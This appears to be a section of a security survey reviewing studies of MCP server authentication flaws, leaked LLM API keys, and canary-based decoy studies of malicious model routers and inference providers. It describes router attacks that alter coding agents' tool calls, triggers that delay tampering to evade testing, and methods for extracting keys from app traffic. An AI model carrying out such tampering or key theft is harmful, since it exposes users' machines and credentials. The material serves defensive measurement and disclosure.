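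Every server had at least one of these flaws. The paper gives the total as 325, although its counts for the separate types add up to 335.

Flaws can be more serious in combination. On a server for editing documents, the researchers changed the return address in a login link, removed the one-time secret, and found that the stolen code alone was then enough to obtain a token. The missing secret may have mattered less than they suggest, since an attacker who writes the link can supply their own secret, as in the consent attack.

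All 119 tested servers had flaws, but they do not represent all servers with OAuth. The researchers started with the 2,428 servers that used OAuth and kept the 1,118 that advertised dynamic registration, because testing the others would have required registering with each one by hand. They then removed duplicates, servers that did not work, and 316 that they could not access because of strict company controls. The remaining 119 are 5% of the servers with OAuth, and all of them let strangers register and log in. A high rate of registration flaws is roughly what one would expect in that group, and the 316 servers with strict controls may well be safer.

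Flawed OAuth logins also occur outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen, in which 97 of 100 ordinary OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. Among the providers that supported the one-time secret, 43% could be made to accept a login without it. The 68% in the MCP sample is higher, but the two samples are too different for a precise comparison.

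The study led to nine CVE IDs, entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Seven were for open registration, one was for the document editor, and one was for the customer records exposed without a login. A CVE ID confirms that a particular product had a flaw but does not show that anyone exploited it. The researchers used their own accounts, stopped before taking over anyone else's, and did not look for signs that others had already exploited the flaws.

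### The August 2026 audit

A later study, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), scanned for MCP servers four times in July 2026, using eleven sources that included software registries, MCP server directories and internet search engines. It confirmed 640 servers and ran automated security tests on 414 of them. Of those tested, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth.

The paper's discussion calls this the rate of "unauthenticated servers", which it is not. A server without OAuth may still require a fixed token or an API key. Padilla counted servers that needed no credential at all in only one of the four scans, and there were 106 among 464. Put side by side, the two studies look less contradictory than their headlines:

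| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| No credential needed | 40.55% of 7,973 | 22.8% of 464 |
| No OAuth | 69.5% of 7,973 | 91.8% of 414 |

Padilla's choice of servers probably explains much of the remaining gap in the second row. A server with correctly implemented OAuth refuses callers without a token and points them to its login page. The audit excluded servers that returned authentication errors, so it would have dropped many that used OAuth. The 91.8% figure therefore covers only servers that responded to the test program without requiring authentication.

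The first row shows the opposite pattern, with fewer open servers in the later study. The studies used different sources and each covered only part of the population, so this difference does not show that security improved. Padilla notes that the internet-scanning company Censys listed about 21,000 MCP endpoints in May 2026.

The most worrying result is Padilla's count of 687 tools, with names such as `run_command`, that run commands on the server's own machine and required no credential. An attacker who finds such a tool can send commands directly to the server without having to trick a language model. The count is a total across all 640 servers, and one server can offer dozens of tools. It is based on the tools' names and descriptions and on harmless test commands, so it may include some tools that run code in an isolated environment built for that purpose.

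The number of affected servers is a better guide. Padilla rated 41 of the 464 servers in the third scan and 35 of the 296 in the fourth as critical, or roughly one in ten, and describes these as the ones that let anyone run commands. This is much lower than one might assume from the figure of 687, but still serious, because each of those servers might hold API keys for other services.

The tests also flagged servers for specific flaws, including 29 for request forgery and 38 for command injection, in which text in a tool's arguments runs as a command. Padilla, who worked alone, warns that these counts are estimates because nobody has measured how often the testing program is wrong. The 68 vulnerabilities that Padilla verified by hand and reported to maintainers are more certain.

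Of the 464 servers in the third scan, 193 were gone three days later, which is consistent with the tests and demonstrations described in the earlier study. Only 9 of the 41 critical servers had disappeared. Padilla infers that the most dangerous servers stay online because they support real work. This is a guess based on only 41 servers, but if it is right, the high turnover is little reason for reassurance.

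Zhou and colleagues found that 29% of servers relied on fixed tokens or API keys, but neither study tested how well these protect the servers. Padilla reports that such tokens were often predictable or even empty among the servers in the vulnerability reports. A long random key is much safer, as long as nobody publishes it by mistake.

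## Scans for leaked API keys

Developers publish working keys by mistake in web pages, phone apps, public code and AI training data. Researchers and security companies have scanned all of these. Their totals range from a few dozen affected apps to more than a million keys, mainly because the scans searched different material and counted different things.

### How a scan works

Many providers give their keys a recognisable format. OpenAI's begin with `sk-`, for example. A scanner searches text for such patterns and tests each match by sending the issuer a request that needs a valid key but changes nothing, such as asking which account the key belongs to. If the issuer accepts the request, the key is live. If it refuses, the owner may have revoked the key, or the text may never have been a key.

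*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the second step matters. The researchers used TruffleHog, an open-source scanner, to search the landing pages of about 10 million websites as recorded in September 2025. They then tested the candidates for 14 providers. Of about 2 million candidates, 1,748 were live. The table gives the total and the figures for six of the providers.

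| Provider | Candidates | Live keys | Share live | Sites with a live key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 1.9 million | 119 | 0.006% | 272 |
| Cloudflare | 45,046 | 20 | 0.04% | 28 |
| AWS (Amazon's cloud) | 1,515 | 283 | 19% | 4,693 |
| OpenAI | 1,037 | 181 | 17% | 256 |
| Stripe (payments) | 654 | 277 | 42% | 322 |
| Telegram | 219 | 186 | 85% | 257 |
| All 14 | about 2 million | 1,748 | 0.09% | 9,804 |

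The overall share of live candidates is tiny mostly because the scanner's pattern for GitHub tokens matches any string of 40 hexadecimal characters, and websites use such strings for many other purposes, such as tracking visitors. Excluding GitHub and Cloudflare, about 21% of the remaining candidates were live.

OpenAI's format is much more distinctive, so most of the 856 candidates that failed were probably real keys that someone had already revoked or replaced. Counting every OpenAI candidate would still have overstated the number of usable keys almost sixfold.

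A live key may have little value, because the check for OpenAI keys shows only that OpenAI accepts the key, not what the key permits or whether the account has any credit. The scan also missed some live keys, because it covered only one page per site and a pattern search cannot find a key that a site stores in pieces. The 256 sites found with a live OpenAI key, about one in 40,000 of those scanned, are therefore a minimum.

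### How keys get into web pages

About 84% of the exposures were in JavaScript, the code a website sends to visitors' browsers. Of these, 62% were in bundles, which are files a build tool makes by combining many scripts.

Bundling can expose a key even when the developer has followed the usual advice to keep it in the server's environment settings and write only the setting's name in the code. When the build tool prepares the site for release, it may replace that name with the key, and the bundle then goes to every visitor. Scanning the source code would not find the key, because the source contains only the name.

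Web frameworks try to prevent this with a naming rule. In one popular framework, only settings whose names start with `NEXT_PUBLIC_` are supposed to go into the bundle. One site owner told Demir and colleagues that an add-on had overridden such a rule and copied every setting. Another had mistakenly named a private token `PUBLIC_CLOUDFLARE_TOKEN`.

Forty recipients of the researchers' warnings explained why the keys were exposed, and eight of them cited bundling. Others had forgotten to remove test code or believed that the key was safe to publish. In about 14 responses, recipients indicated that they already knew about the exposure. One developer had scrambled the keys so that scanners would not flag them, but a visitor's browser or a patient attacker can still unscramble them.

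Some sites exposed keys that were not their own. About 24% of the OpenAI keys appeared in scripts loaded from another company's server, the highest share for any provider. One careless supplier can expose the same key on many sites, which helps explain how 283 AWS keys appeared on 4,693 sites.

### Removal and revocation

The researchers searched copies of the same pages from up to five years earlier and found that the keys had been public for an average of 12 months. This is a poor estimate of how long a typical leak lasts, because a scan on one date is much more likely to find a leak that lasts for years than one that lasts a day. The average also excludes any time the keys stayed online after the scan. OpenAI keys had been public for less time than most, partly because fewer developers were using OpenAI's services five years earlier.

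The researchers reached the owners of about 1,700 sites by email. Over the next two weeks, exposures fell by half, from 1,405 to 706, and OpenAI exposures fell by 71%. The number of live keys fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. Many owners had evidently deleted the key from the page without revoking it. Anyone who has already copied such a key, or who finds the old page in a web archive, can still use it.

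After almost six months, 660 keys were still live, more than half of the original number. The number of exposures had risen again to 1,019. The researchers think developers had republished keys by accident, which is plausible if the cause was an unfixed build tool.

### Access through iPhone apps

A phone app that calls a model API directly has to carry a key, and encryption does not hide that key from the phone's owner. The owner controls one end of the connection and can install a certificate that lets a proxy program decrypt the app's traffic. An attacker can therefore get the key by downloading the app and inspecting its traffic on their own phone.

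*Mind your key* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 444 free iPhone apps with LLM features. Testers sent a set prompt through each app and recorded the traffic. The researchers then resent the recorded requests from a computer, replacing the prompt with a harmless message and usually limiting the reply to a few words. This test is stricter than the one for websites because it normally confirms that the model will produce text at the developer's expense.

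Of the 421 apps whose traffic suggested a leak, 282 still gave usable access. The others had expired credentials, servers that no longer worked, or restrictions that blocked the repeated request.

| What the app exposed | Apps | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|---|
| A model provider's API key in plain text | 54 | Use the developer's account for anything the key permits |
| A bearer token for a backend | 136 | Send requests through the backend until the token stops working |
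| A backend with no authentication | 92 | Send requests through the backend without any credential |

Of the 54 plaintext keys, 42 were for OpenAI and seven for Google's Gemini. In 28 of these apps, the same request revealed the developer's system prompt.

The usual remedy is to move the key to a backend, a server run by the developer that adds the key to the app's requests and forwards them to the model provider. The key then never reaches the phone. But an attacker usually wants free use of the model, and doesn't need the key for that if the backend forwards anyone's requests. The 92 open backends were confused deputies of this kind, forwarding strangers' requests at the developers' expense. One of them also let the caller choose the model and supply a system prompt.

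The 136 apps with bearer tokens did check for a credential. A bearer token works for whoever presents it. Many of the tokens were JSON Web Tokens, signed pieces of text that can include an expiry date. The researchers copied the token the app had received and used it to send their own prompts.

It is debatable whether this counts as a leak, because the backend had issued the token to the tester's own phone, and many apps with user accounts work the same way. The danger depends on how much the backend lets one user do. If it allows 20 short questions a day, a copied token is of little use to an attacker, but if it forwards unlimited requests of any kind, the token is nearly as useful as an API key. Leaving these apps out reduces the share with a leak from 64% to 33%, or 146 of 444.

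The study may also have missed some cases. Another 85 apps resisted interception, for example by adding their own encryption, and some of their backends may have been just as open.

### How few apps were fixed

Gao and colleagues notified the developers of all 282 apps and repeated the original requests 90 days later.

| Result after 90 days | Keys and open backends (146 apps) | Bearer tokens (136 apps) |
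|---|---|---|
| Still worked | 36 | 30 |
| Refused as unauthorised | 27 | 51 |
| Server unreachable | 47 | 36 |
| Rate limit or other error | 36 | 19 |

The test showed that only 66 apps, or 23%, were still exploitable. The paper puts the figure at 72%, which is every app except the 78 in the second row (28%) that it counts as fixed. That 72% includes many apps that could no longer be reached.

The 28% may also overstate the repairs. In the 51 cases with bearer tokens, the backend rejected an expired token, but a normal token would have expired within 90 days even if the developer had never read the warning. The clearest repairs were in the 15 apps whose developers revoked a plaintext key and the 12 whose developers added authentication to an open backend.

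Of the 66 apps that still worked, 31 had open backends. Their developers had no leaked credential to revoke, so they would have had to add a way to check callers and probably release a new version of the app, which is much more work than replacing a key.

Of the tokens that still worked, thirteen had no expiry mechanism and one was valid until 2125. Another had a one-hour lifetime, but the backend accepted it 128 days after it expired.

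According to Firerun's *Firebase Blocks AI Logic Apps Without App Check on Nov. 2* (2026), Google's app-building platform, Firebase, would start rejecting AI requests without proof that they came from a genuine copy of the app on November 2, 2026. Developers could postpone the change until January 21, 2027.

### Earlier app studies

*Your Key is Mine*, a conference poster by three of the same researchers, Gao, Wang and Zhang, is an early version of the iPhone study. It reports leaks in 52 of the 203 apps that called an LLM, or 25.6%. The later paper gives a similar rate of 26% in one place, but the similarity seems to be a coincidence. The 26% matches 282 divided by all 1,092 apps the researchers sampled, including hundreds that they could not test or that had no LLM features.

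A fairer comparison leaves out bearer tokens, which the poster did not count.

| | Poster (203 apps) | Later study (444 apps) |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext provider key | 18 (9%) | 54 (12%) |
| Open backend | 34 (17%) | 92 (21%) |
| Either | 52 (26%) | 146 (33%) |

The two studies agree fairly well, and both found more open backends than plaintext keys. The small increase could easily be due to better detection in the later study.

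On Android, researchers can often read an app's code directly, so they can find a key without running the app. *LM-Scout* (2025) used this method. According to a poster by Gao and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues examined 2,600 apps, found LLM keys written into the code, and could bypass restrictions on model use in 127 apps, largely because of insecure key handling. The 127 apps may not be a subset of the 2,600, and getting around a daily limit is different from obtaining a key, so these figures do not show whether Android or iPhone apps are safer.

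### Public code and push protection

The largest count of live credentials comes from public code. In *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026), Truffle Security, the company that makes TruffleHog, describes a scan of 224 million repositories on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The company scanned a copy of the repositories completed in August 2025 and tested the credentials in July 2026. The 543,699 that still worked included passwords for databases and cloud services as well as API keys.

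Truffle Security sells products for finding leaked credentials, so it benefits when readers find the problem alarming. The live test makes the total hard to inflate, but the title is misleading. The count excludes revoked credentials, so all the credentials in it were necessarily unrevoked.

The median age of 784 days has a similar problem. The company measured age from the last change to the file until the test in July 2026. Since the copy was almost a year old by then, no credential in the count could be much less than a year old. A key that leaked in 2024 and was revoked a week later would not be counted. The median therefore covers only credentials that still worked when tested, and a typical leaked credential may work for a much shorter time. Still, it is worrying that so many work after two years, including one from 2009.

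Truffle Security also reports that the number of live credentials per million files rose from 3.72 for files last changed in 2014 to 11.62 for those last changed in 2025. Developers may have become more careless, but the number would rise somewhat even if they had leaked keys at a constant rate, because owners have had 11 more years to revoke the credentials from 2014.

GitHub's main defence is push protection, which checks code as a developer uploads it and blocks the upload if it contains a recognised secret, though the developer can override the block. GitHub turned it on by default for public repositories in February 2024, and Truffle Security estimates that it has roughly halved the rate at which recognised credentials reach public code.

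Push protection doesn't help with credentials that were already public, and it recognises only some formats. In the scan, 51.8% of the live credentials were of types that it did not block by default. These included Google API keys, of which Truffle Security found 33,343 that were live. GitHub has since extended the list of default formats, according to its *Secret scanning coverage updates* (2026).

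A separate GitHub programme sends leaked keys to the companies that issued them. OpenAI joined in 2021, when GitHub (2021) said participating companies would automatically disable such keys within seconds. An OpenAI key leaked in public GitHub code should therefore not stay valid for long. But the programme covers code on GitHub, so it would not catch a key that a build tool inserts into a website's bundle. GitHub also does not require participating companies to revoke the keys they receive.

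### Keys for AI services

Most of the credentials in Truffle Security's total are unrelated to language models. The two largest categories were Google Cloud service accounts (69,041) and MongoDB databases (51,067). Google API keys came third. Some may give access to Gemini, but many probably serve only maps or other features. An LLM application can also use cloud and database credentials for its tool APIs, though a scan usually doesn't show which program a credential was meant for.

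GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts AI services separately. GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning, found 1,275,105 leaked secrets for these services in public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes to code) during 2025, 81% more than in 2024. Much of the increase reflects growth in public code, since the number of public commits grew by 42.7%, but leaks per commit still rose by about 27%.

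GitGuardian counted leaked secrets, so its figure is not comparable with Truffle Security's count of secrets that still worked. GitGuardian notes that keys from newer AI vendors are more likely to get past push protection, which makes sense because GitHub has to learn each vendor's key format before it can block the keys.

### Training data, chat logs and agent files

Public code and web pages also end up in the datasets that developers use to train models. Truffle Security scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and found 221,303 live credentials in 6,003 datasets (Ayrey, 2026, *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*). Its smaller scan of Gitee, a Chinese code-sharing site, found about 26,400. The same key can appear in several places, so adding these totals to the one for GitHub could count some keys more than once.

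Many of the credentials were probably of little use to a thief. Half of the MongoDB databases the keys opened were smaller than 2.8 megabytes, and many had names that suggested a tutorial. But a few could have been very damaging. One GitHub token belonged to the founder of a widely used MCP registry, whose account was linked to the official MCP organisation. Ayrey does not say that anyone misused it. An attacker with write access to a popular MCP server's code could have altered the tool for everyone who installed it.

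The scan also found 237 Hugging Face tokens with permission to change models or other files. These are about 0.1% of the total. Scans of AI training data mostly find other kinds of credentials.

One AWS key leaked when someone pasted code containing it into a chatbot and the conversation became part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats. Other datasets then copied it about 18 times. Deleting the original message would not have removed those copies, so the owner's only reliable remedy was to revoke the key.

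Coding agents create similar records, because their logs can contain the files they read and the output of the commands they run. The plain-text configuration files that many local MCP servers use are another likely source of leaked keys. Scanners can find these keys only in published files, and many logs and configuration files stay on private computers. A count based on public files would therefore be a poor measure of how many keys agents expose to other programs on the same machine.

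### How old Google keys came to unlock Gemini

A leaked key can also become more dangerous after it leaks. For years, Google told developers that the keys for services such as Maps were not secrets. A website had to include its key in the page so that Google knew which project to charge. Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, explains how some of these keys turned into credentials for Google's language models:

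1. A developer creates a key for Maps and publishes it in a web page, as Google's instructions recommend. By default, the key works for every Google service that the project has enabled.
2. Perhaps years later, a colleague enables the Gemini API in the same project to try out an idea.
3. The old key now works for Gemini too. Google does not warn anyone that this has happened.
4. A visitor who copies the key from the page can use Gemini at the project's expense and may be able to read files that the project has uploaded to it.

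This sequence can happen without anyone making an obvious mistake. A scanner that tested the key before the second step would have correctly classified it as harmless.

Leon, who works for Truffle Security, searched a public archive of web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 keys that Gemini accepted. One was on the website of a Google product and had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. Google first replied that the behaviour was intended, but reclassified it as a bug after seeing examples from its own sites.

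Phone apps contain many more Google keys. PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI* reports that the security company Quokka scanned 250,000 apps and found such keys in 39.5%. This percentage indicates how many apps could be affected if someone enabled Gemini in the wrong project, not how many have keys that work for Gemini.

From May 7, 2026, Gemini blocked unrestricted keys that had been unused for a long time. From June 19, it refused all unrestricted keys, as Google announced on its developer forum. This closed the route Leon had described, because Gemini now accepts only keys restricted to particular services.

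Google is also replacing the old type of key. Its new "auth keys" work only for Gemini by default, and each is tied to a specific identity whose permissions the developer can limit. According to Google's documentation, Gemini would start rejecting the old keys in September 2026, even restricted ones.

Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) describes the change as fixing the core problem, and that seems right, because a Maps key can no longer become a Gemini key without anyone noticing. However, a developer who puts one of the new keys in a public app still exposes it. Google says it can quickly block new keys that it detects as leaked, which would limit the damage if Google finds the key before a thief has used it much.

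### What the totals count

The scans differ in what they searched, what they counted and how much of the result concerns AI services.

| Scan | Material searched | Result | Tested? | Part concerning AI services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demir and colleagues | Landing pages of about 10 million sites | 1,748 keys | Yes | 181 OpenAI keys |
| Gao and colleagues, poster | 203 iPhone apps that called an LLM | 52 apps | Yes | All |
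| Gao and colleagues, later study | 444 iPhone apps with LLM features | 282 apps | Yes | All |
| Truffle Security, GitHub | 224 million repositories | 543,699 credentials | Yes | A minority, including some Google keys |
| Ayrey | 187 million dataset files | 221,303 credentials | Yes | Includes 237 Hugging Face tokens |
| Leon | One archive of public web pages | 2,863 keys | Yes, with Gemini | All |
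| GitGuardian | 1.94 billion code commits | 1,275,105 secrets | Not a count of live keys | All |

The news report *28,000 Exposed Git Repositories Leak Credentials* (Abdullahi, 2026) counts repositories with active credentials rather than individual keys, and one repository can hold many keys.

The percentages can't be compared directly either, because they describe different kinds of samples. The 64% for iPhone apps covers only apps selected because they used an LLM, while the one in 40,000 for OpenAI keys covers websites of every kind, most of which probably have no LLM features. Even if websites that call an LLM were as likely to leak a key as these iPhone apps, the two figures would still be about this far apart.

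None of the scans measured how often thieves use leaked keys. That would require the number of keys that leaked during some period and the number of those that an outsider then used. The scans that tested whether leaked keys worked counted only those that still did on a particular day, and they did not record who else had found them. The model provider has usage logs, but a thief's requests may look like the owner's.

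The keys that thieves use most may be the least likely to show up as active in a scan. An owner who receives a very large bill will probably revoke the key, so a scanner that finds it a month later will record it as inactive. A key may still work after several years because nobody found it or because its account has nothing worth stealing.

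## Decoy studies of routers and key thieves

Decoys can let researchers observe real attackers at work, which neither scans nor laboratory experiments can do. A scan can find a leaked key, for example, but not the thief. The usual decoy is a canary credential, which researchers plant and then watch for use, since nobody has a legitimate reason to use it. Researchers have used decoys to test routers, the companies that run models behind those routers, and servers that hold model API keys.

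### How the bait works

The most common bait in these studies is a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. It works like this:

1. The researcher creates a real AWS key for an account that contains nothing, or for a role that is not allowed to do anything.
2. The researcher puts the key in one place only, such as a single prompt, and records where.
3. A thief copies the key and tries it. Amazon logs the attempt.
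4. The researcher looks up the key in the records and learns which copy leaked.

In a decoy study by the security blog ai.rud.is (2026), the planted role had a policy that denied every request, but each refusal still showed which action the thief had tried. Within seconds of taking a key, the thieves' software tried to run a language model on Amazon Bedrock, a service that sells access to models from several companies.

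Thieves who want free use of a model have a reason to take AWS keys as well as keys from OpenAI or Anthropic. *Beyond valid credentials* (McCloskey, 2026) describes credential-harvesting platforms that check which account a key belongs to, list the available models and then try several Anthropic models. McCloskey also found two scripts that work through lists of stolen keys and save the ones that can run a model.

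A canary key opens nothing, so it reveals little about what a thief would do after getting in. For *LLMjacking in the Wild*, the security company Entro leaked working AWS keys with limited permissions. The first probe came 17 minutes after a leak on average, and 9 minutes in the fastest case. These times measure how quickly thieves find a key in public, while ai.rud.is measured how quickly they try one they already have.

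Tracebit, which sells canaries, argues that any interaction with one is suspicious by definition. That is broadly right, but some kinds of bait provide stronger evidence than others.

| Bait | What reveals its use | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AWS key | Amazon's log of the attempt | A secret scanner checking whether the key is live |
| Unique web address | A visit to the researcher's web server | A security system or link preview opening it |
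| Password for a test server | A login attempt | Few, because logging in takes a deliberate step |
| Key to a cryptocurrency wallet | A payment out of the wallet | Practically none |
| Decoy server on the open internet | The requests it receives | Routine scanning of the whole internet |

### Tests of 428 routers

Liu and colleagues used canaries to test 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. They bought access to the paid routers on Taobao and Xianyu, two Chinese online marketplaces, and from shops built with Shopify. They found the free ones in public online communities.

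The researchers defined two main attacks. In payload injection, the router changes a tool call after the model has written it, and the application executes the changed version. In secret exfiltration, the router copies API keys or other secrets from the traffic it handles. The router doesn't need to alter the traffic, so the customer sees a normal reply.

A tester can detect injection by examining the tool calls a router returns, without executing them. To detect theft, the researchers passed canary credentials through the routers and watched for anyone using them later.

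They also defined two variants of payload injection that are harder to detect. Dependency-targeted injection attacks the software packages a project depends on. A single changed package name in an install command is easy to overlook, and it can bring the attacker's code onto the developer's computer. In conditional delivery, the router injects its code only when some condition holds.

| Observed behaviour | Routers |
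|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 9 (1 paid, 8 free) |
| Used triggers to evade detection | 2 |
| Touched the researchers' AWS canary credentials | 17 |
| Took cryptocurrency using a planted wallet key | 1 |

Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that one router began changing instructions only after 50 requests, and that another targeted sessions in which the coding agent executed commands without asking the user. Targeting those sessions makes sense for an attacker because, in the laboratory tests of altered replies, agents that approved their own actions executed every malicious call.

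All 17 routers that touched the AWS keys were free, according to Help Net Security. Some of them may also be among the eight free routers that injected code, so between 17 and 25 of the 400 free routers (about 4% to 6%) did at least one of these things. Theft seems to have been more common than tampering, which is unsurprising because a customer can inspect an altered reply but may not notice that a key was copied.

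The theft count is a less certain measure of how many operators are dishonest. A canary shows only that a key leaked somewhere behind the router's address. The thief may be the operator, an intruder on the operator's server, or another company to which the router forwards requests. If several of the 17 routers shared a supplier, one thief could account for the thefts at all of those routers. The customer has lost the key whoever took it, so the thief's identity matters more for assigning blame than for deciding whether to use the router.

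### What the percentages mean

One of the 28 paid routers was dishonest, a rate of 3.6%. The sample is so small that the true rate could be very different, and the exact 95% confidence interval is about 0.1% to 18%. The eight injecting routers among the 400 free ones give a rate of 2%, with an interval of about 0.9% to 3.9%.

It would be wrong to conclude that paid routers are more dangerous. If exactly 2% of paid routers injected code, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 28 would be:

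1 − 0.98^28 ≈ 43%

The result is therefore consistent with paid routers being as bad as free ones, much better, or much worse.

The intervals account for chance but not for how the researchers found the routers. Calculating them assumes that the sample was drawn at random from some larger group, but nobody has a list of all routers to draw from. The rates are most relevant to someone who picks a router from the same kinds of shops and communities.

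The decoy studies are a poor guide to enterprise gateways. A large company usually contracts with an established supplier, which has more to lose from a scandal than an anonymous seller, or runs router software on its own servers, with no outside operator to worry about. An attacker can still get into the software itself, as happened to the LiteLLM router in March 2026. Enterprise gateways may well be much safer on average, but a study that did not sample them cannot show that.

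Within the sample, the count of nine is probably too low. The researchers must have sent enough requests to set off the router with the 50-request trigger, but they would have missed one that waited for 5,000 requests or for the name of a particular company. A router that tampers at random is also easy to miss. If it altered one reply in a hundred, a tester who sent 50 requests would have only a 39% chance of seeing an altered reply.

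The count of stolen keys is probably also too low, because a canary key reveals a theft only when someone tries to use it. Thieves who save keys for later or recognise them as decoys don't appear in the results.

### Routers behind routers

Many routers buy access from another router instead of connecting directly to a model provider, and that router may buy it from a third. The customer chooses only the first router and usually cannot see the others, though each can read and alter the traffic.

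Suppose a request passes through four routers, and each has a 2% chance of injecting code, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)^4 ≈ 7.8%

Using the ends of the confidence interval instead of 2% gives a range of about 3% to 15%.

The routers in a chain are probably not independent, because they have business relationships. A careless operator is more likely to buy from a dishonest supplier, and one person may run several of the routers. If bad routers cluster in the same chains, a smaller share of chains contains any bad router. If the four routers in a chain are always all honest or all dishonest, the risk is 2%. As long as each router has a 2% chance of being bad, the risk cannot exceed 8%, however the routers are related.

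A more basic problem with the calculation is that Liu and colleagues tested each router from the customer's side, so their result already includes whatever the router's suppliers did. If a free router passed requests to a dishonest one that injected code, the test would have counted the free router as injecting. The best estimate for a customer who picks one of these routers at random is therefore still 2%, not 8%. The chain calculation would be appropriate if someone had measured each operator separately, which would be difficult without the operators' help.

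Two more experiments by Liu and colleagues show how an honest router can expose its customers. In one, they deliberately leaked an OpenAI key on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where people share API access. People used the key to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4 and to run more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The traffic from at least one session contained several credentials.

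The other experiment used poorly secured relays (simple routers) on 20 domains and 20 network addresses. The relays received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses and became part of working chains of routers.

| What passed through the weak relays | Amount |
|---|---|
| Billed tokens | About 2 billion |
| Codex sessions | 440 |
| Projects or machines in those sessions | 398 |
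| Credentials exposed | 99 |
| Sessions that could run commands on the user's computer | 440 |
| Sessions that did so without asking the user | 401 |

The 440 sessions came from almost as many projects or machines, so they did not all come from one heavy user. The users probably did not know their requests were passing through a stranger's server. If an attacker had owned the relays, they could have altered the replies and run commands without anyone's approval in 401 of the sessions.

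That is 91% of the sessions, which supports the view of Fu, Li and colleagues that most users let coding agents approve their own actions, at least among people who use cheap or shared access. Developers at a company with strict rules may behave differently.

A decoy relay also raises an ethical problem that a canary key does not. The 99 credentials belonged to real people who had not agreed to let researchers see their traffic.

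### Two million prompts

Even with an honest router, a customer can lose secrets at the inference provider, the company that runs the model. Inference providers often run the same open-weight models at different prices, and routers such as OpenRouter choose among them. The largest decoy study so far covers these providers. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how a team at the security company Dragos sent nearly 2 million prompts containing bait to widely used AI services.

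The team sent the prompts from July to November 2026. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) lists the bait as AWS keys for an empty account, passwords for test servers, unique web addresses and references to private code repositories. The team used each secret once, in one prompt to one provider, and controlled the systems that would receive any attempt to use it.

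*Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) traced about 2,000 routes from customer to model, with an average of roughly 1,000 prompts per route. That would be enough to get past a trigger like the 50-request one. However, this kind of bait reveals stolen prompts but does not reveal altered replies.

A unique secret identifies the route that leaked it, but a route can include a router, a reseller and a provider, each of which can read the whole prompt. Researchers can narrow down the source by comparing routes that overlap. The provider is the likely source if secrets sent to it leak whichever router carries them, while a router is suspect if secrets leak only when it is involved. McDaniel reports an example of the first pattern, in which automated programs visited planted web addresses two or three days after a request, regardless of the router.

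This method is limited because comparing routes requires accurate information about who forwards requests to whom, which the companies involved did not always provide. Several hundred of the routes ran through a system that nobody could identify, and one router forwarded requests to a marketplace it had not disclosed. One seller also added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt.

### Breaches, curious resellers and automatic visits

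*Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) found that intruders had broken into at least three inference providers. None of the three knew until the researchers told them, and the earliest breach dated back to mid-July. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that at one provider the thieves got every request the team sent during a few short periods, and were testing some of the keys within hours. At the other two, the stolen requests included some marked for zero data retention, a setting under which the provider should not routinely store prompts or replies.

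A test of the first provider on a day outside those short periods would have found nothing wrong, which is why the study had to run for months.

McDaniel, who works for the secret-scanning company GitGuardian, concludes that zero data retention is a promise and not a control. That is fair, but the setting was meant to limit what a provider keeps, not to stop an intruder. Someone inside the provider's systems can still copy a prompt while the model is processing it. Zero data retention should reduce the damage from a breach, though, because an intruder cannot read prompts from before the break-in if the provider really deleted them.

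Thieves made tens of thousands of API calls with a couple of hundred stolen AWS keys, an average of at least 50 calls per key. The ratio of stolen keys to the 2 million prompts is about one in 10,000, but this is not the chance of losing a key in any given prompt, because the known thefts were concentrated at particular providers. The risk was very high for some customers during some periods and may have been close to zero for many others.

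Other secrets leaked without any break-in. One marketplace sent each request to whichever reseller offered the lowest price, and a reseller who turned on logging could read the requests they received. The resellers Dragos traced seemed to be individuals on home internet connections who tried the planted passwords one at a time. McDaniel writes that, as far as the researchers could tell, no person was involved in testing the stolen secrets. This seems right for the AWS keys but fits these resellers less well.

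The most ambiguous evidence is that the systems of one Chinese AI lab, which Dragos does not name, opened the web addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. They did so for about two-thirds of the prompts marked for zero retention or no data collection.

A visit of this kind can happen without theft. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, said in a November 24 notice that its security monitoring had extracted addresses from some requests, saved them in a log and visited some of them automatically. It said it had switched this off on the affected paths it had confirmed and had found no other sign of prompts or replies reaching outsiders. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible because security software often checks links for malware. Even so, the log stored addresses from the prompts of customers who had asked for nothing to be stored.

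In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one model served by one provider. It withdrew the status from some endpoints as a precaution, so not all 125 were necessarily leaking data. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own service.

News coverage, such as *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026), mentions the three hacked providers alongside the three removed ones. They may be the same companies, but neither Dragos nor OpenRouter has said so. A provider that was never hacked could also have been removed for ignoring its own data policy.

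OpenRouter lists providers' own notices, which offer some independent confirmation. The title of the notice from Together, a large inference provider, refers to "prompt leakage for requests in June and July of 2026". Dragos sent its first prompts after June, so its canaries could not have detected any leakage that month.

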